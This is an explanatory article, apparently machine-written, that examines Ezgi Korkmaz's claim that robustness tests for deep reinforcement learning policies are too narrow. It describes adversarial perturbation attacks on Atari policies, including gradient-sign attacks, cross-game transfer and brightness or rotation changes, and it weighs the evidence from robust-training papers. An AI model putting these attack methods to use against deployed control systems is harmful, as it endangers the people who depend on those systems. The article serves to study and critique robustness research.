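# Ezgi Korkmaz's argument that robustness evaluation of deep reinforcement learning is an AI safety issue

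## What Korkmaz argues, and the reinforcement learning behind it

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error. The network picks an action, the environment returns a reward, and training adjusts the network so that it collects more reward over time. Researchers have used the method to play Atari games and Go and to control robots. Networks trained this way can fail badly when someone alters their input very slightly, and some researchers now develop training methods meant to make them robust to such alterations. Ezgi Korkmaz, a machine learning researcher, argues that the tests used to judge this robustness are too narrow, and that this is a problem for AI safety.

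The argument has four steps:

1. Policies are fragile. A policy is the rule, here a neural network, by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. Changes too small for a person to notice can ruin its score.
2. The field tests robustness mainly against computed changes inside an epsilon-ball, which is the set of all observations within a fixed mathematical distance, epsilon, of the original one.
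3. Policies that pass this test still fail under other changes, such as a shift in brightness or a slight rotation, and the training that gets them through the test gives them new defects, such as distorted estimates of what their actions are worth.
4. Calling these policies robust therefore misleads anyone who has to decide whether to deploy them.

Researchers disagree about whether robust training makes policies do worse outside the epsilon-ball and, if so, whether calling them "robust" is misleading. Hardly any dispute that policies are fragile or that the epsilon-ball is the usual test.

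Korkmaz holds a PhD in artificial intelligence and machine learning from University College London and was recently at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Most of Korkmaz's argument appears in three single-author conference papers: *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

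### Policies, rewards and Q-values

Nearly all the experiments use the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games. In Pong, among the simplest of these, the agent moves a paddle up or down to return a ball. It gains a point when the opponent misses the ball and loses one when it misses the ball itself. A match ends when one side reaches 21, so scores range from −21 to 21. The network's input is typically the last four frames of the screen, each converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels.

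For each available action, the network outputs a Q-value, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action now and the best actions afterwards. Later rewards count for a little less because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, often 0.99, once for every step of delay. A point won 50 steps from now counts for about 0.6 of a point.

Suppose the ball is heading for the bottom of the screen and the network outputs Q-values of 0.6 for "down", 0.1 for "stay" and −0.5 for "up" (the numbers are invented). The policy is greedy, meaning it takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the paddle goes down. If something in the picture shifts the outputs to 0.2 for "down" and 0.3 for "up", the paddle goes up and the agent loses the point.

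Standard training fits the Q-values by making them consistent from one step to the next. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the algorithm computes the temporal difference loss:

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

If the network gave "down" a value of 0.6, no reward arrived, and the best Q-value in the next state is 0.8, then the target is 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79. Training therefore raises the 0.6 a little. This loss does not account for how the Q-values change when the picture changes slightly.

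### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the observation, computed using a network to change the policy's action. The idea came from image classification, where Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2014 that changes invisible to people could make a network mislabel a picture. Researchers applied it to reinforcement learning in two 2017 papers.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked trained policies on four Atari games, using three different training algorithms. They used the fast gradient sign method, which works out, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would do more to push the network away from its preferred action, and then moves every pixel by the same small amount epsilon in the harmful direction:

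$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ is its output over actions, and $J$ is a loss that grows as the network moves away from its preferred action. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.001 cut scores by half or more in many cases. That is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so converting the attacked image to that format restores the original exactly. In one Pong example, the policy chose the right move on the original frame but missed the ball on the altered one. Huang and colleagues also computed perturbations on one policy and applied them to another trained for the same game. These did less damage, but still a good deal in most games.

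The other 2017 paper, Kos and Song's *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, mapped which action a policy takes as the image moves away from the original in different directions. Small changes to the image could change the action drastically. Kos and Song also mapped the actions of networks retrained on perturbed images, which gave an early look at how a defence affects a policy's decisions.

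Attacks of this kind need a size limit, or the attacker could simply replace the picture. The limit is the epsilon-ball, which Korkmaz writes as

$$D_\epsilon(s) = \{\hat{s} : \lVert s - \hat{s} \rVert_p \le \epsilon\}$$

The subscript $p$ denotes the distance measure, which is usually the largest change to any single pixel. Under the usual definition, a policy is robust if, for every state, its top-ranked action is the same throughout the ball around that state.

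### Robust training

Attacking a policy during training, so that it learns from the attacked frames, does not always protect it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, compared their method with a policy trained this way on Pong. That policy scored 10.1 without an attack and −21, the worst possible score, under attack.

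Their alternative adds a penalty to the temporal difference loss. They named the method SA-DQN, for state-adversarial deep Q-network. Korkmaz writes SA-DDQN, after the "double" variant of Q-learning underneath it, and usually cites the paper as "Huan et al.", from Huan Zhang's first name. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_s \max\left\{ \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \; \max_{a \ne a^*(s)} Q_\theta(\hat{s}, a) - Q_\theta(\hat{s}, a^*(s)), \; -c \right\}$$

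where $a^*(s)$ is the action the policy prefers for the original observation, $B(s)$ is the epsilon-ball around it and $c$ is a small positive constant. It is easiest to read from the inside out. At some altered observation $\hat{s}$, take the highest Q-value among the rival actions and subtract the Q-value of the original favourite. A negative result means the favourite is still ahead. Then search the ball for the $\hat{s}$ where this difference is greatest, which is the worst case. In the Pong example the worst case was 0.3 for "up" against 0.2 for "down", a penalty of 0.1. Training pushes that number down until the favourite leads by at least $c$ everywhere in the ball, and from there the floor at $-c$ removes any further gain.

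So the penalty is lower when the policy's first choice has a stable lead. It doesn't measure whether that choice is good, which is left to the temporal difference loss, or how the remaining actions are ordered, which is where Korkmaz later locates much of the damage to Q-values. Korkmaz's 2023 paper reproduces the floor at $-c$. The formulas in the 2024 and 2026 papers omit it, which matters because without a floor, training can always lower the penalty by widening the gap further.

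A theorem motivates the focus on the top action. Zhang and colleagues prove that the most value a policy can lose to the strongest permitted attacker is bounded by a constant times the largest change the attacker can cause in the policy's action probabilities. The constant is

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|$$

with $\max |R|$ the largest single reward. A greedy policy either keeps its action or switches, so the change in probabilities is 0 or 1. If no point in any ball switches the action, the bound is zero and the policy loses nothing. If even one does, then at γ = 0.99 the bound comes to about 19,800 times the largest reward, when no policy could lose more than 200 times that amount. For greedy policies the theorem is all or nothing, and the penalty aims at "all".

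The method works against the perturbations it was designed for. With epsilon at 1/255, or one brightness level per pixel, attacks lowered the standard Pong policy's score from 21 to −21, while the SA-DQN policy still scored 21. One version of the method also computes guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs, which lets Zhang and colleagues prove, frame by frame, that no perturbation in the ball would have changed the action. They could prove this for every frame of the Pong test runs and for 47.5% of actions in RoadRunner, a busier game.

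A second method, RADIAL, comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). It computes the lowest and highest Q-value each action could take within the epsilon-ball and penalises overlap between the chosen action's range and the other actions' ranges. It weights each overlap by the difference between the two actions' Q-values, so the penalty for confusing "up" with "down" is large when one of them loses the point and almost zero when both are equally good.

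Oikarinen and colleagues decline to call their approach a "certified defense" because it cannot provide certificates on data it has not seen, so they consider the label misleading. They also suggest that their framework could extend to rotations and changes of colour or brightness. Zhang and colleagues concede that for most tasks nobody can certify the reward, only the stability of actions. But they introduce their work with the aim of ensuring safety under worst-case uncertainty, and illustrate it with a car that hits a wall because its GPS reading is off. A reader could easily take "robust" to cover more than changes of one brightness level per pixel, and Korkmaz attacks this wider reading.

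Korkmaz's 2026 experiments include a later method of this kind, Optimal Robust Policy (ORP), which Li and colleagues published in 2024. Other researchers describe a different conflict between robustness and performance. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, also an ICLR 2026 paper, reports that standard policy optimisation tends towards policies that score well when undisturbed but remain vulnerable.

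### Measuring the damage

Atari games score on very different scales, so Korkmaz converts each fall in score into a number called the impact:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{changed score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{minimum score}}$$

The clean score is what the policy achieves with unaltered observations, the changed score is what it achieves with altered ones, and the minimum is the lowest score the game allows. An impact of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the score fell to the minimum. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, an impact of 0.5 would correspond to a score of 0, an even match. In one Pong experiment, Korkmaz used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the action, and the average score fell from about 21 to −20.8. The impact is (21 + 20.8) / (21 + 21) = 41.8 / 42, or about 0.995.

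The formula measures each policy's loss against its own clean score, so policies from different training methods can have the same impact but different scores. In Zhang and colleagues' results for Freeway, a game about crossing a road, the standard policy scored 34 undisturbed and the SA-DQN policy with guaranteed bounds scored 30. If some change halved both scores, both policies would have an impact of 0.5, but the standard policy would still lead by 17 to 15. Someone choosing between the two would therefore want the raw scores as well.

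### How the safety claim developed

The 2023 paper mentions safety almost in passing. After noting that SA-DDQN and RADIAL had both appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Korkmaz calls it "of great and critical importance in the lines of AI-safety" to set out their limits and actual capabilities. In the harshest passage, Korkmaz argues that, from a security point of view, the effort put into making policies robust "has been misdirected" and has produced policies less robust than standard training does. Korkmaz supports this by comparing policies under natural changes, which are simple alterations, such as changes in brightness or blur, that require no knowledge of the policy.

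By 2024, Korkmaz's claim was about deployment. In the impact statement of that year's ICML paper, Korkmaz cites autonomous vehicles and new AI regulation and writes that it is crucial to understand the problems policies may cause "before these policies are deployed in real life". The paper supported this with a new finding that, in some games, the sensitivity of robustly trained policies fluctuated more from state to state than that of standard ones.

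Korkmaz introduced the word "unsafe" later that year in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe*, a NeurIPS workshop paper that summarizes results from four earlier papers and adds no new experiment. Korkmaz describes an "acknowledged consensus" that "robust deep reinforcement learning policies are safe and robust" and declares it false, but cites no source for the consensus. The caveats from the inventors of SA-DQN and RADIAL suggest that they, at least, would have stated it more carefully. Showing that a policy is less robust to brightness changes is also not enough to show that it is unsafe, because safety depends on where the policy is used and what happens when it fails.

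Korkmaz then widened the subject to large language models and other foundation models (large general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks). In the abstract for a 2025 tutorial at the AAAI conference, *AI Safety*, Korkmaz promises to explain how current learning paradigms "fall short on providing safety, robustness and generalization". All five of the abstract's references are to Korkmaz's own papers on reinforcement learning. In slides dated 1 February 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Security and Safety*, Korkmaz writes more bluntly that "robust reinforcement learning is not robust" and that a long line of research "does not even ask the right research question". Neither document adds data to the conference papers, on which the case rests. Korkmaz's homepage also links to posts about individual papers on the blogs of UCL and Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

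Korkmaz's strongest wording is in the ICLR 2026 paper, which describes the products of robust training as "both in fact unsafe and misaligned" and calls for "an urgent reconsideration of safety-concerned training". This time Korkmaz presents new theorems about simple linear cases and new Atari experiments on how robust training changes Q-values. "Misaligned" here largely refers to policies that rank their second-best and worst actions wrongly, a narrower sense than is usual in AI safety.

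## Whether small computed perturbations are the right test of robustness

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker or the environment can know and change. Korkmaz objects to two assumptions in the usual one. The first is that the attacker has everything Korkmaz thinks the attack requires, as listed in a footnote in the 2023 paper: access to the policy's perception system, details of its algorithm, architecture and training data, and the means to compute and insert perturbations while the policy runs. The second is that the attacker may only use images inside the epsilon-ball, on the theory that people would not notice such small changes.

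Giving the attacker more knowledge makes the test harder, since a policy that withstands an attacker who knows its weights will also withstand, within the same ball, one who doesn't. A defender can treat the extra knowledge as a safety margin. The size limit, by contrast, makes the test easier because it leaves out every image outside the ball, so most of Korkmaz's case has to rest on the objection to that limit. The real-time requirement is also less demanding than it sounds. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that common attacks need about 0.02 seconds per frame.

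The epsilon-ball corresponds poorly to what people notice. A person would barely notice if every pixel in a Pong frame became one level brighter, or if the whole frame moved one pixel to the right. At an epsilon of 1/255, the epsilon-ball includes the brighter frame but excludes the shifted one, because pixels at the edge of the game's ball switch between ball and background and change by far more than one level.

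Even inside the ball, the usual test can miss the worst case. Researchers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several small steps in a harmful direction. Oikarinen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure that finds the actions a perturbation in the ball might cause at each time step, then takes the one the policy values least. On RoadRunner, with perturbations of at most 1/255, the SA-DQN policy scored 44,300 under PGD and 0 on the stricter measure. The true worst case could be well above 0, because the stricter measure can include actions that no perturbation in the ball would cause.

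### Perturbations computed on another policy

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, published a year before the main critique, Korkmaz (2022) tested the assumption about knowledge. Korkmaz took a standard policy, picked one random frame and computed a small perturbation that would change the policy's action there. Korkmaz then added the same perturbation to every frame seen by a different policy, one trained with SA-DDQN. In a harder version of the test, the two policies had been trained on different games. Random noise of the same size did almost no harm.

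These are the impacts on the robustly trained policies, averaged over ten episodes:

| Game | Random noise | Pattern from the same game | Pattern from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.0 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |

For Pong and RoadRunner, the other game was CrazyClimber, a game about climbing a building. So an attacker can do serious damage without seeing the robust policy or even the game it plays. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a post on the Mila blog, Korkmaz concludes that the power an attacker needs is "substantially lower" than researchers had assumed. Huang and colleagues found in 2017 that attacks transfer within a game, and Korkmaz extended this finding to transfer between games and to robustly trained policies.

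The result doesn't contradict the guarantee that Zhang and colleagues obtained for every frame of their Pong runs. If the Pong score fell to the minimum, either the pattern lay outside the ball that the guarantee covers or Korkmaz's SA-DDQN policy lacked the same guarantee.

It also doesn't show that robust training made the policies more vulnerable. In the same paper, Korkmaz applied transferred patterns to standard policies. With one attack method, the impacts from same-game and other-game patterns were 1.0 and 0.946 in Pong, 0.764 and 0.496 in BankHeist, and 0.961 and 0.816 in RoadRunner. The robust policies did as well or better in all six comparisons. This is only a rough check, because the two sets of figures may come from different attack methods. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, the standard BankHeist policy lost much less (0.118 and 0.022).

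### Brightness, blur and a slight tilt

The 2023 experiment drops the computed perturbation and replaces the epsilon-ball with a different measure of closeness. Korkmaz calls a change $\xi$ a high-sensitivity direction for a policy $\pi$ if it satisfies two conditions:

$$\mathcal{P}(s,\, s+\xi(s,\pi)) \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every state } s, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{changed}}] < \delta \cdot \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{clean}}]$$

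The first condition requires the changed image to look similar to the original. Epsilon now limits the perceptual similarity distance $\mathcal{P}$ instead of the change to each pixel. The second condition requires the expected total reward to fall below a fraction δ of its normal value. With δ = 0.5, the policy must lose more than half of its normal expected reward.

In this first version, $\xi(s,\pi)$ can depend on the policy, as an adversarial perturbation does. A stricter version allows only $\xi(s)$, which depends on the image alone and must work against every policy in a given set. Natural changes are meant to fit the stricter version.

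Korkmaz measures perceptual similarity distance with LPIPS, which runs both images through a vision network and compares the activations at several layers. It normalises the activations, weights and squares their differences, averages over positions in the image and adds up the layers. Identical images have a distance of 0. The measure's inventors found that it tracks human judgements of similarity.

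Korkmaz tried six natural changes on standard policies for five games, with ten runs each:

- brightness and contrast, which multiplies each pixel by α and adds β
- median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood
- rotation, by 1.4 to 5 degrees
- shifting the image by one or two pixels in at least one direction
- compression artefacts, the blocks and ripples that appear when an image loses fine detail
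- a perspective transform, as if the camera had tilted, that moves the corners by at most one to three pixels.

For comparison, Korkmaz used the Carlini–Wagner attack. The table gives the impact first and the perceptual similarity distance second:

| Game | Carlini–Wagner attack | Brightness and contrast | Perspective transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.982 / 0.066 | 0.966 / 0.031 | 0.998 / 0.040 |
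| JamesBond | 0.451 / 0.262 | 0.913 / 0.011 | 0.865 / 0.012 |
| Pong | 0.995 / 0.613 | 1.0 / 0.219 | 0.996 / 0.014 |
| Riverraid | 0.928 / 0.271 | 0.951 / 0.215 | 0.968 / 0.042 |
| TimePilot | 0.567 / 0.134 | 0.663 / 0.105 | 0.624 / 0.044 |

In JamesBond, the most striking case, the attack cut the score to 285, while a change in brightness and contrast cut it to 45 and moved the image only about a twenty-fourth as far from the original. Across all six changes and five games, 27 of the 30 altered images were closer to the original than the attacked image was. The exceptions were blur in BankHeist and TimePilot, and compression artefacts in TimePilot. The changes had a higher impact than the attack in 24 of the 30 cases, but often by very little, since both reduced the score to almost nothing.

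The comparison of distances is weaker than that count suggests. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises pixel changes, so its perceptual distance need not be small. Other computed attacks come much closer to the original image. In Freeway, Sun and colleagues measured a distance of 0.0018 for PGD at 1/255, against 0.035 for a one-degree rotation and 0.074 for a one-pixel shift. At 15/255, PGD's distance was 0.167, larger than both. Whether natural changes look smaller than computed ones therefore depends on the attack and its epsilon. At the radius that robust training usually targets, the computed ones look smaller.

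Some of the natural changes are also large. In Riverraid, Korkmaz set α to 2.4 and β to −275. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel of 200 becomes 205, but a pixel of 100 becomes −35, and every pixel below about 115 turns black. Korkmaz calls these changes visually imperceptible. Sun and colleagues found that only small ones are, and say people can easily see the three-degree rotation and the larger shift that Korkmaz used in Pong. The settings also differ from game to game. If Korkmaz chose them by seeing which ones lowered the score, the changes did use some information about the policy.

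The basic finding still holds up. When Sun and colleagues retested four of the changes, a one-degree rotation lowered a standard Pong policy's score from 21 to −20. Two automatic detectors missed the small rotation and the one-pixel shift in Freeway, though they detected PGD perturbations at 15/255.

Imperceptibility matters less here than either side implies. An attacker may need to avoid notice, but changes caused by something like a loose camera can be obvious. It matters more whether the right action stays the same, as it does when the screen in Pong is slightly tilted and a person can still play. Sun and colleagues see a weakness in Korkmaz's changes because they keep the ball in the same place relative to the paddles, so a defence that cleans up the image can undo them. For testing a policy this is an advantage, because the right action is unchanged. By contrast, Sun and colleagues'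 own attack can erase a pedestrian from a driving scene, and a human driver shown that picture would also keep going.

### Whether standard training holds up better

Korkmaz's stronger claim is that robust training leaves policies less robust than standard training does. The best evidence is the 2023 paper's curves showing the impact on performance as brightness, contrast, rotation and compression artefacts increase. When the brightness shift β was between 3.1 and 20, the robustly trained policy collapsed almost completely, while the standard one was barely affected. Shifts that small are hard to dismiss as unrealistic.

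Korkmaz's brightness result is also puzzling. Assuming β is on the 0 to 255 scale, making every pixel three levels brighter stays inside a ball of radius 3/255. When Oikarinen and colleagues attacked SA-DQN policies with PGD at that radius, the Pong policy still scored 21 and the BankHeist policy scored 1,213, against 1,238 without an attack. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) reports similar robustness in Pong, where SA-DQN scored at least 18.7 against three attacks at 3/255 but collapsed at 15/255. A policy that withstands a search for harmful patterns at three levels seems unlikely to fail when every pixel is made 3.1 levels brighter. The search may miss this pattern, or Korkmaz's policies may have been more fragile than the ones other groups tested. Zhang and colleagues have released their trained policies, so someone could repeat the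 brightness test on those.

Korkmaz also applied all six changes to SA-DDQN, RADIAL and standard policies for BankHeist and Pong, using the settings from the first experiment. Of the 36 impacts, 32 are above 0.95. When every policy collapses under a change, the impacts don't show which is more robust. The four exceptions are all robustly trained policies. The largest is SA-DDQN under blur in BankHeist, with an impact of 0.003 compared with 0.983 for the standard policy. The others are SA-DDQN under brightness and contrast in BankHeist (0.881), and SA-DDQN and RADIAL under blur in Pong (0.805 and 0.901). Korkmaz notes that the settings were not tuned against the robust policies, which may have helped them.

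Korkmaz explains the overall pattern by arguing that computed perturbations mostly add fine detail to an image, so training against them leaves a policy exposed to broader changes. The blur result is consistent with this, because blur mainly alters fine detail, whereas a change in brightness alters the whole image at once.

On the paper's web page, Korkmaz says standard reinforcement learning "is robust to imperceptible natural perturbations". But in the paper's first experiment, changes that Korkmaz also calls imperceptible ruined the performance of standard policies in all five games. The brightness curves support only a narrower claim, that standard policies tolerate some small changes that robustly trained ones don't. Agents without robust training also did badly in the later *KAGE-Bench* (2026), where their average return fell from −125 to −632 when only the brightness changed.

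Independent tests that compare the two kinds of training under natural changes are rare. Sun and colleagues ran one while evaluating their own attack, and it doesn't favour standard training overall. These are the raw scores:

| Change | Pong, standard | Pong, SA-DQN | Freeway, standard | Freeway, SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
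| Rotation, 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shift, 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

SA-DQN scored higher in five of the eight comparisons, tied one and lost two. Two of the five wins mean little, since −18 and −20 are still heavy defeats in Pong. SA-DQN clearly won on brightness and contrast in Pong and on blur in Freeway, and clearly lost on rotation in Freeway. It also scored lower under the shift in Freeway, but may have lost a smaller share of its clean score. If that clean score was 30, as Zhang and colleagues reported for their SA-DQN policy, it lost 20%, while the standard policy lost about 24% of its 34.1.

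The same paper has some evidence for Korkmaz from outside Atari. Sun and colleagues' attack uses an image generator to produce realistic but false frames, well outside the epsilon-ball. In a driving simulator, the standard policy had a higher average score than three robustly trained ones in all four versions of the attack, though several gaps were tiny or within the noise. In Freeway, however, all three robust policies did better than the standard one every time.

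Oikarinen and colleagues compared their own method, RADIAL, with standard training on three ProcGen games, which generate their levels automatically. They trained policies on 200 levels of each game and tested them on levels from the full range. RADIAL and standard training scored almost the same on FruitBot (26.08 and 26.09) and CoinRun (6.66 and 6.65), and RADIAL scored somewhat lower on Jumper (3.85 and 4.22). New levels are a different challenge from a tilted image, but these scores don't fit Korkmaz's broader claim that standard training generalises "much better".

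The published results show that robust training can fail badly under natural changes and sometimes does worse than standard training, but they don't establish that standard training is more robust to such changes in general. Korkmaz nonetheless repeated the general claim in the 2024 ICML paper, citing the 2023 results.

### What the defenders promised

Defenders of robust training can reply that nobody promised a certificate for the epsilon-ball would also cover rotation. Oikarinen and colleagues say their work addresses "only a specific axis of robustness". They also reject the label "certified defense" for their own method and warn that such terms can "sound very convincing to a non-expert", which is close to Korkmaz's complaint.

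Korkmaz answers that researchers presented these methods as robust in a broader sense. In the earlier paper *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), Korkmaz says Zhang and colleagues claimed better robustness to "natural noise" as well as to adversarial perturbations.

The wording of Zhang and colleagues' paper partly supports this. They begin with observations that contain "natural measurement errors or adversarial noises", and say the robustness they study matters for sensor noise and measurement errors. They also expect their penalty to help real-world policies, such as those that control robot hands. But they describe the permitted changes as bounded errors close to the true state, and in their Atari experiments they test only attacks at 1/255. That description covers a little sensor noise but not a rotated camera. Their theory would allow the set of permitted changes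 to include rotations, but they didn't train on such a set.

The reply is therefore a good defense against any charge that the certificates are false, and Korkmaz's experiments don't show that they are. It is a weaker defense of the word "robust", because both groups justified their methods by citing broader problems than the ones they tested. Even Oikarinen and colleagues, despite their caution, say in their introduction that policies for cars and robots must withstand "adversarial (and non-adversarial)" perturbation.

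Methods that train for visual variety, without an epsilon-ball, have the same difficulty. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several of them on simulated robot-hand tasks. PIE-G held up fairly well as changes in colour and background grew, but much less well as the camera moved further. SGQN held up better against camera changes than against the others. A developer who called either method robust would have to specify which change it is robust to.

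## What robust training does to a policy's weaknesses and learned values

Korkmaz has also studied where a policy's weak points lie after robust training, and whether the training distorts its Q-values.

### Where the weak points go

In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz computed the smallest Carlini–Wagner perturbation that would change a policy's action, both for standard policies and for policies trained to be robust with SA-DDQN. Korkmaz then used a Fourier transform to split each perturbation into spatial frequencies, from low (broad shading across the screen) to high (differences between neighbouring pixels). In all three games (RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway), the perturbations that worked on robust policies had more of their energy at low frequencies than those that worked on standard policies.

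This fits Korkmaz's explanation of why some robust policies still performed well under blur but failed under small brightness shifts. It doesn't show that robust policies are more sensitive to broad changes than standard ones. The smallest attack on a standard policy alters fine detail, but a broad change large enough to fool the robust policy might also fool the standard one. Testing this would require restricting the attacks on both policies to low frequencies.

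All these perturbations were smaller than 1/255, the limit that SA-DDQN is supposed to withstand, and Korkmaz concludes that an attacker can overcome the certified defence. That depends on whether the policy was trained with guaranteed bounds. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, trained SA-DQN both ways. They could certify every action in Freeway and 99.1% in BankHeist when they used the bounds, but only 25% in Freeway and none in BankHeist when they didn't. No perturbation within the limit can change a certified action, so Korkmaz probably attacked policies trained without the bounds.

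In the 2021 paper, Korkmaz also mapped weak points by blacking out one pixel at a time and, whenever this changed the action, recording how much lower the policy's own Q-value was for the new action. With robust training, the weak pixels in RoadRunner moved from several rows to a single column. In BankHeist, where some of the standard policy's weak pixels were on the fuel gauge, the pattern hardly changed.

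In these maps, weakness is concentrated in fewer pixels after robust training. Korkmaz measures how concentrated a map is by dividing the sum of its entries by the square root of the sum of their squares. If $k$ pixels are equally weak and the rest have no effect, the result is $\sqrt{k}$. In Pong it was 49.8 after standard training and 1.95 after robust training, as if the number of weak pixels had dropped from about 2,480 to 4, out of 7,056. It also fell in the other three games. Blacking out a bright pixel goes far beyond the epsilon-ball, so robust training seems to have given some protection outside the ball too. The measure doesn't show how harmful the remaining weak pixels are.

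The 2024 paper introduces a more general method, RA-NLD (robustness analysis via non-Lipschitz directions), which looks for weak points that many states share:

1. Run the policy and, in each state, convert its Q-values into probabilities, with higher probabilities for higher-valued actions.
2. For each pixel, compute how quickly the preferred action loses probability as the pixel changes. These numbers form a gradient $g$, with one entry per pixel.
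3. Multiply every pair of entries in $g$ to get a matrix, the outer product $gg^\top$, and add up these matrices over all the states visited.
4. Find the eigenvector of the total with the largest eigenvalue. This is the pattern of length 1 that best matches the gradients overall:

$$\mathcal{G} = \underset{\lVert z \rVert = 1}{\arg\max} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \langle z, g_i \rangle^2$$

Suppose the screen had only two pixels, and the gradients in two states were (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Their average is zero, which would hide the policy's sensitivity to the first pixel in both states. Their outer products are identical, so they add up instead of cancelling, and the eigenvector is (1, 0). It has one entry per pixel, so Korkmaz can display it as an image.

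The images show that the weak points of robust policies sit in a few separate patches, away from the weak points of policies given standard training. The images also vary by chance. Two runs of the same policy scored 0.99 in Freeway but only 0.49 in Pong on Korkmaz's measure of similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. A difference between two Pong images is therefore weak evidence that robust training moved the weak points.

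Korkmaz also recorded the size of the gradient in each state. In RoadRunner and Freeway, it varied much more over time for the robust policy, which Korkmaz calls "extreme instability". A policy that is insensitive in most states and fragile in a few could produce the same plot. When the preferred action leads by a wide margin, its probability is close to 1 and small changes to the image barely affect it, so the gradient is close to zero. Robust training widens that margin, so any states where it is still narrow stand out as spikes. The plotted gradients are also standardised, so they show variation more than overall sensitivity. An attacker who can choose when to attack would still benefit from the spikes.

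### Two proofs about distorted values

The first theorem in the 2026 paper concerns linear Q-values, which change at a constant rate as the observation changes. Korkmaz takes two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, at a distance of 1 from each other, and two actions. With epsilon at 0.05, the values are:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True values in $s_1$ | 0.005 (epsilon/10) | 0 |
| True values in $s_2$ | 0.8 | 1.0 |
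| Robust values in $s_1$ | 0.8 | 0.7 |

As the observation moves a distance $\xi$ from $s_1$ towards $s_2$, the value of action 1 is $(0.8 - \epsilon/10)\,\xi + \epsilon/10$ and the value of action 2 is $\xi$. The two are equal at $\xi = \epsilon/(2+\epsilon)$, about 0.024, which is inside the ball. An attacker can therefore make the policy choose the wrong action in $s_1$ by shifting the observation 0.03 towards $s_2$. Every linear function that matches the four true values has this flaw.

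Korkmaz then replaces the values in $s_1$ with 0.8 and 0.7. Action 1 still ranks first in $s_1$, and the lines now cross a third of the way to $s_2$, well outside the ball. But the policy's estimated value for action 1 is now 0.8, while its true value is 0.005. In general, the estimate is too high by a factor of 8/epsilon, which is 160 here.

Robustness doesn't require an error that large. Raising the value of action 1 from 0.005 to 0.011 would move the crossing point outside the ball. Keeping action 1 at 0.005 and lowering action 2 from 0 to −0.006 would also do this, without overestimating any action's value. The theorem proves that exact values and robustness can conflict when Q-values are linear, but it doesn't show how often they conflict in a neural network, whose Q-values can be nonlinear between the two states.

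The example also concerns a state where the choice of action matters little. Choosing the wrong action in $s_1$ once loses 0.005, while other values in the example go up to 1. Repeated mistakes of this size could add up to as much as 100 times the single loss at γ = 0.99, but only if the attacker could cause one at every step.

The second theorem is closer to actual training because it includes the SA-DQN penalty. There are two states and three actions, and every action leads to the other state. Suppose the true values in one state are 1, 0.12 and 0.10, which fit the proof's conditions. The proof raises the first and third by 10% and lowers the second by 10%, giving 1.1, 0.108 and 0.11. The best action is now overvalued, and the other two have swapped ranks. With epsilon at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the temporal difference loss rises by about 0.007 but the penalty falls by about 0.19, so the distorted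 values have a lower total loss than the true ones.

This proof depends on leaving out the floor at $-c$ in the original SA-DQN penalty. With the true values, the best action leads by at least 0.74 everywhere in the ball. If $c$ is 0.74 or less, the floor gives both sets of values the same penalty, and the true values have the lower total loss because their temporal difference loss is zero. With a larger $c$, distorting the values could still lower the total loss, but only until the lead reached $c$. The overestimate is also much smaller than in the first theorem. It stays below 25% in the full proof, which Korkmaz gives in *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*.

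### Forcing the second-best action

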